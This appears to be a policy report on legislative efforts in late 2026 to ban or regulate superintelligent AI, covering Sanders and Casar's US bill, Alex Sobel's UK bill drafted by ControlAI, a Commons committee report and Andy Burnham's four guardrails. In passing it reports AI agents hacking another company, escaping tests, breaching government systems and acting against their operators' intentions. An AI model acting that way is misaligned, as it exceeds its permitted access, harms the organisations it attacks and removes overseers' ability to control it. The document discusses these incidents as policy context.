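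In early September, the bill had no cosponsors in Congress apart from Casar, who sponsored it in the House. Forkast described it then as more of a "legislative marker" than an immediate threat to the industry. The bill still had no bill number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September, and ABC News considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

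Other legislators proposed milder rules. On the day of the first announcement, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to Common Dreams. It would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. In June, a bipartisan group in the House had released a draft AI law that would override some state laws, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. A member of Congress who wanted to respond to the Hugging Face attack could support either proposal and avoid a fight with the industry.

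Republicans outside Congress were sometimes more receptive. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, attended a conference on AI legislation with Sanders in mid-September. The two had already united in opposing data centres. Democrats considering a presidential run in 2028, including Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, were also producing their own AI plans. Competition of this kind created an opening for the British climate bill, but all the main British parties eventually promised a climate law, whereas no Republican leader had promised a law banning superintelligence.

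### Trump, the United Nations and the technology executives

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day before the unveiling, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He said, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", and promised to keep the United States ahead of China. Xi was on a state visit to Washington that week, and Sanders urged Trump to use it to negotiate limits, including a ban.

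*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives appealed to the UN on 23 September to act on AI. By then, the heads of several AI companies had broken with Trump over regulation. ABC News lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those calling for more government oversight.

The appeal helped the sponsors by making their concern look less eccentric, but it did not endorse their bill. An executive can ask the UN for common rules because those rules would also bind competitors, while the bill would stop American companies first. The UN also cannot impose such rules on the United States, which can veto any binding resolution in the Security Council. Casar criticized voluntary promises based on each company's own tolerance for risk, saying no other industry worked that way.

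The administration's tone softened slightly in the autumn. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). In early November he said he did not mind "guardrails" that kept the United States competitive with China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). That objection would apply to the bill, which would freeze the leading companies' main work.

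### After the November elections

The elections on 3 November did not immediately affect the bill, because the members elected in 2024 keep their seats until January 2027. The bill seems to have had no committee hearing or vote by early December. It will lapse when the old Congress ends, and Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it.

A sympathetic committee chair in the new Congress could then hold hearings, where witnesses would at least have to argue about the bill's definition of superintelligence and the conditions for ending the pause. Passing the bill would be much harder while Trump could veto it.

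## The UK bill in Parliament, September to December 2026

In July 2026, Alex Sobel announced that he would introduce a bill in September to ban superintelligence. In his PoliticsHome article, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he described an attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and he called it "an early warning shot". ControlAI had published its draft bill in May, before the incident gave Sobel a new argument for it.

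Sobel also cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently the chief scientific officer of the AI Security Institute. Irving had said that the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet, and that the world should try hard to follow it. The government would find it difficult to dismiss Irving as a campaigner, though his statement did not endorse a British law.

### Ten minutes in the Commons

The day before Sobel presented the bill, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave MPs the government's account of the summer's incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that AI agents had taken serious actions their operators did not intend. He added that the length of cyber tasks advanced models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, which is more than a fivefold increase each year.

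Ministers and campaigners therefore agreed on many of the facts but disagreed about what to do. Narayan wanted Britain to develop and use the most advanced AI while getting better at controlling it.

Sobel spoke on Tuesday 8 September. According to Pinsent Masons, he told MPs that no company, government or individual knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He compared such AI to a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and said Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. He emphasised national security and sovereignty more than human extinction, which probably made his case easier for Conservatives to support.

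The House let Sobel introduce his bill, but this is weak evidence of support because MPs often let Ten Minute Rule bills be introduced without a vote. The bill's purpose, as Stan quotes it, matches the opening of ControlAI's draft almost word for word. Both would prohibit the "development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems.

The government refused to back the bill the same day. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not consider it the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

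### The letter to the prime minister

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham asking him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027. They proposed starting with "a coalition of the willing", so Britain would not have to wait for every country to agree.

ControlAI published the letter. Stan lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians among the signatories, who included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, signed alongside the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland.

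ControlAI's earlier statement, which asked only for binding regulation, had 93 signatories at Westminster by May. The letter asked for much more and had at least three quarters as many signatories, although the two groups may not overlap completely.

The peers among the signatories cannot vote on a bill in the Commons. Former ministers have useful experience and contacts but no power over the government's position. Serving ministers could not have signed without resigning, because they have to support government policy in public.

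On the day of the letter, Lord Goldsmith also submitted a written question asking what discussions the government was having with other countries about international rules for superintelligent AI. Lord Wood replied for the Foreign Office on 28 September (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He repeated that existing regulators should control most AI at the point of use. He also pointed to the AI Security Institute's work with similar bodies abroad and to an international network on measuring advanced AI, which Britain chairs and whose members include the United States and the EU. He did not mention a treaty or China.

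This answer was about cooperation on research and testing. Sharing test results could help countries agree that a system was dangerous, but it would not require any of them to stop building it.

### Narayan's claim that Britain already had a ban

At Labour's autumn conference, Narayan said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. His reasons, as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, were that Britain did not have the energy supply or data centres to build a superintelligence and that copyright law made it illegal to develop an advanced language model there. Narayan therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

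Neither reason amounts to a ban. A shortage of electricity and data centres is a practical obstacle that investment could remove, and the government was trying to attract that investment. Copyright law restricts which material a company may copy without permission, but it does not prohibit any kind of AI. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law", because a developer could train a model on its own material or buy licences. A developer that ignored the law would risk a civil claim from copyright owners, but probably not criminal prosecution.

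Copyright law also does little about training abroad. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in England for training a model on its pictures, but dropped that part of its claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

Narayan's argument was also hard to reconcile with his written statement about three weeks earlier, in which he wanted Britain to develop the most advanced AI. If copyright law really prevented this, the government would have to change the law or give up its ambition. But his answer was politically interesting because he told people who wanted a ban that they already had one, instead of defending a right to build superintelligence.

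### Other pressure on ministers

Other parliamentarians were asking for AI laws at the same time, mostly without calling for a ban. On 4 September the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents' escape (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate government action. That committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress for people harmed by AI. It wanted developers to take more responsibility, because they could often pass liability on to the businesses that used their systems.

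Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. He also confirmed that he had not written to his Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before.

News from AI companies and their customers kept the subject in the newspapers. According to Breese, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly. Breese also cites reports that AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

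By 12 October Narayan sounded less reluctant to legislate. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised to pass laws "wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone. He told an audience at Imperial College London that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little until Parliament created an inspectorate in 1833, initially with four inspectors. He thought the AI Security Institute, with more than a hundred technical experts, gave Britain the expertise to understand and respond to advanced AI.

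The comparison supports part of ControlAI's case. Sobel's bill would also need inspectors. The 1833 inspectors could act because they had a law to enforce, while the Institute still had no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

Narayan also spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", as if its arrival were settled, whereas Sobel's bill assumes that governments can still prevent it.

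### What happened to the second reading

The bill's second reading was due on Friday 13 November. The Commons almost certainly did not debate it that day, though it is unclear exactly what happened to it. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. It would not be the first if MPs had debated a ban on superintelligence six days earlier.

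The government opposed the bill, so the likeliest explanation is that the House ran out of time or somebody objected.

Sobel could choose another Friday, but other bills would probably come ahead of his. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the parliamentary session ends.

It is also unclear whether Parliament has printed the bill's text. Members often leave this until shortly before second reading. The version ControlAI published on 7 September is the best guide to what Sobel wants, but he could still correct or shorten it. If the aim was publicity, the bill had achieved that by the end of September, regardless of what happened on 13 November.

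### Ten gaps in British law

On 18 November Byrne's committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, published a report that ministers could act on more easily. The committee had opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond to their testimony, and the AI Security Institute and senior officials followed them, according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

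The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements:

- The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- It has no legal power to get access to models.
- Nobody independent has to verify companies' safety claims.
- Controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models are too weak.
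- Companies do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- They do not have to report incidents.
- The government lacks powers to restrict or halt the deployment of a model.
- There are too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, the internal numbers that let anyone run a copy.
- People harmed by AI do not have good enough ways to get redress.
- Whistleblowers need stronger protection.

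The lack of controls on companies' internal work is the gap most relevant to the summer's incidents, which happened during testing. The committee included training and containment, departing from the approach ministers had defended in January and September.

The committee recommended ways to fill all ten gaps. It thought Britain might need a combination of targeted laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety.

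Several of these ideas overlap with ControlAI's bill, which would give inspectors access to models, let a minister shut systems down and protect people who report violations. But the committee's summary does not mention ControlAI or Sobel's bill and does not propose a ban on superintelligence. The committee also argued for regulation on different grounds. It wanted AI to spread through the economy, where it might increase output by up to £38 billion a year, and thought this would not happen unless people trusted it.

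A government could fill all ten gaps and still allow a British company to build a superintelligence that had passed the required tests. This makes the report more attractive to ministers than a ban, because they do not have to decide whether superintelligence is possible or controllable. The report also competes with ControlAI's bill, since a minister who wanted to look decisive could adopt the committee's measures and ignore Sobel's.

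The committee promised further reports and asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency to help secure a global convention in 2027. The government normally has two months to reply to a committee, so its response to the report should arrive in January.

### Ben Lake's debate

The day after the committee published its report in November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead a debate on the emerging risks of advanced AI. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, had announced a debate with very similar aims for the evening of 26 October. The November debate was still supposed to be the first, so the October one probably did not go ahead, for reasons that are unclear.

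The claim that Lake's debate was the first needs some qualification. MPs had discussed Sobel's kill switch in the chamber in June as part of a wider bill. PauseAI UK had also helped organise an AI safety debate in December 2025, but that took place in Westminster Hall, a separate debating room.

Before the debate, Lake told Davies that regulation had not kept pace with powerful AI and that companies were racing to build systems able to "outcompete humanity". He wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence", and a British effort to lead international cooperation through the G20. He pointed out that AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States.

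The House sets aside time for backbenchers to hold such debates, and ministers do not have to do what MPs ask in them. The debates are useful mainly because a minister has to answer in public. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing published in October, gave MPs a short introduction to the arguments and noted that people still disagreed about what the risks were, how likely they were and how best to reduce them.

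### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham went much further than his ministers had when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs, on 30 November. He read aloud parts of a letter he had received from the AI Security Institute the day before, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

The Institute told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. It did not know how far the process could go, or whether AI might eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but was "highly uncertain" about this.

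Burnham was less cautious than his advisers, warning that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" where the Institute had described a serious possibility. He also told the chairs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, had just suffered an attack that he suspected involved AI. Some of the rise in reports may have come from organisations looking harder for AI involvement, but the rise gave ministers an immediate reason to act.

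He called for an urgent international agreement based on four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should be a force for good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

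Burnham hoped to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI's opportunities and dangers. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

Byrne asked whether the companies would accept these principles. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that some people in the leading laboratories had told him government intervention was needed. His reply did not settle what happens when a company wants to keep a particular finding secret, and an independent check is of limited use if the company can decide what the public learns from it.

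The government planned to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, and the Institute was to publish details of possible international standards before that month's G20 summit in Miami, where Britain would take over the presidency. As of early December, no draft of the Manchester Compact had appeared.

### How the guardrails compare with clause 32

Clause 32 of ControlAI's bill would require the government to seek an international agreement. Burnham had not accepted the bill but had now promised to seek an agreement of his own. The table compares the clause with his promise.

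| | Clause 32 of ControlAI's bill | Burnham's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Humans always keep control of AI |
| Checks | Inspections | Independent experts check how developers manage risk |
| Enforcement | The agreement must provide for it | None mentioned |
| Countries that refuse to join | Ways to persuade them | None mentioned |
| Openness about risks and incidents | Not one of the clause's main aims | Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly |
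| Benefits of AI | Not one of the clause's main aims | One of the four guardrails |
| Timetable | An international meeting at least every six months | Agreement during the 2027 G20 presidency |
| Reports to Parliament | Every year, with negotiating aims in the first | None promised |
| Legal force in Britain | A duty on ministers | A political commitment |

Burnham did not propose to ban superintelligence, limit the size of training runs or stop any line of research, and this is the most important omission from his plan. ControlAI could argue that his first guardrail implies a ban, since nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. A company could answer that its system was controllable, and Burnham has not said who would settle the disagreement.

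Burnham also identified the danger behind clause 14 of the bill, which would ban automated AI research. He described AI that builds its own successors as the approaching tipping point, but asked only that people remain in control of it. If companies are already using AI to build their next models, applying that principle requires a rule about how much of the work a human must direct. ControlAI's draft has such a rule, but it contains a loophole.

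Burnham's plan also leaves out several of the committee's recommendations. Its guardrails cover independent checks and incident reporting, but he did not promise a legal power to halt a model's deployment, a requirement for evidence of safety before release, or better protection for whistleblowers. He wants people to be able to "step in" when AI goes wrong, but a minister would normally need a law to make a company comply. The only bill he promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government had already rejected the kill-switch amendment to it.

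The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members include the United States and China. However, it works by consensus and cannot make binding law, so a compact would probably be a political declaration unless governments later negotiated a treaty. Trump opposed robust regulation, so any agreement that both he and the Chinese government could accept quickly would almost certainly be weaker than the one in clause 32.

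Burnham could still meet the clause's timetable almost by accident, because a G20 presidency involves frequent international meetings, but these would serve the clause's purpose only if participants discussed a ban.

### How much ControlAI contributed

ControlAI deserves credit for the bill, which it drafted, and much of the credit for the letter, which it published. It had spent almost two years persuading parliamentarians to support its campaign, and Sobel was one of those supporters before he announced the bill. Without ControlAI, an MP could still have proposed a ban after the summer's incidents, but would probably not have drafted 42 clauses and gathered 70 supporters within two months.

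The campaign probably helped bring about Lake's debate as well. A committee of backbenchers had approved a debate on the risks of advanced AI by May, before the incidents became public. If that was Lake's debate, the OpenAI attack cannot have prompted it. His request for binding regulation of the most powerful systems also resembles the wording of ControlAI's statement, but Labour had used similar wording in its 2024 manifesto. All four Plaid Cymru MPs, including Lake, had also signed PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind, so PauseAI UK may deserve some of the credit.

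ControlAI's influence is less visible in the committee's report. Former employees, company representatives and officials gave the opening evidence, and the summary cites agents that broke out of tests and entered government systems to justify new rules. The committee's interest in a convention through the G20 resembles what Sobel and the letter's signatories wanted, but the committee could have reached the idea independently, since Britain was due to chair the G20 in 2027.

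Burnham credited the AI Security Institute, the leading laboratories and other world leaders with prompting him to act. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and he planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. He also praised Rishi Sunak, the former Conservative prime minister, for founding the Institute, and attributed the word "guardrails" to Trump. He did not mention ControlAI in the exchange with Byrne. Peers had acknowledged the group more readily in their January debates.

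A prime minister's silence about a campaign group is not strong evidence that it had no influence, because prime ministers have good reasons to credit official advice instead of lobbyists, and ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office. The order of events is better evidence. In January, as ControlAI's list of supporters in Parliament grew, ministers offered no new law or moratorium. In September, with the incidents in the news and a complete bill before them, they still rejected a ban. Burnham announced his guardrails only after his own experts had warned him about AI that improves itself and company heads had told him they were worried too.

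This suggests that the Institute's advice and the conversations with company heads mattered most to the November statement, and that the incidents and the rise in cyberattacks made both more persuasive. Burnham would probably have said something similar if ControlAI had never written its bill. He might have been slower to promise action at the G20, which Sobel had recommended in July and the 70 signatories requested on 11 September. Later that month, Burnham said AI would go to the top of the G20 agenda. The timing is consistent with their having influenced him, but preparations for the presidency would have raised the question anyway.

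The list of names seems to have been more useful than the bill's wording. It showed Burnham that politicians from the Labour left to former Conservative ministers were worried about superintelligence, so he could talk about losing control of AI without looking eccentric. There is no sign that ministers had adopted any of the bill's clauses by early December. They had taken up the problem ControlAI described but were writing their own response.

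The wording may matter more once officials have to turn four broad principles into an agreement. They will need to define human control and decide what inspectors can see and what happens to a company or country that refuses to cooperate. ControlAI and MIRI can submit their answers officially through the committee's call for evidence on a global convention.
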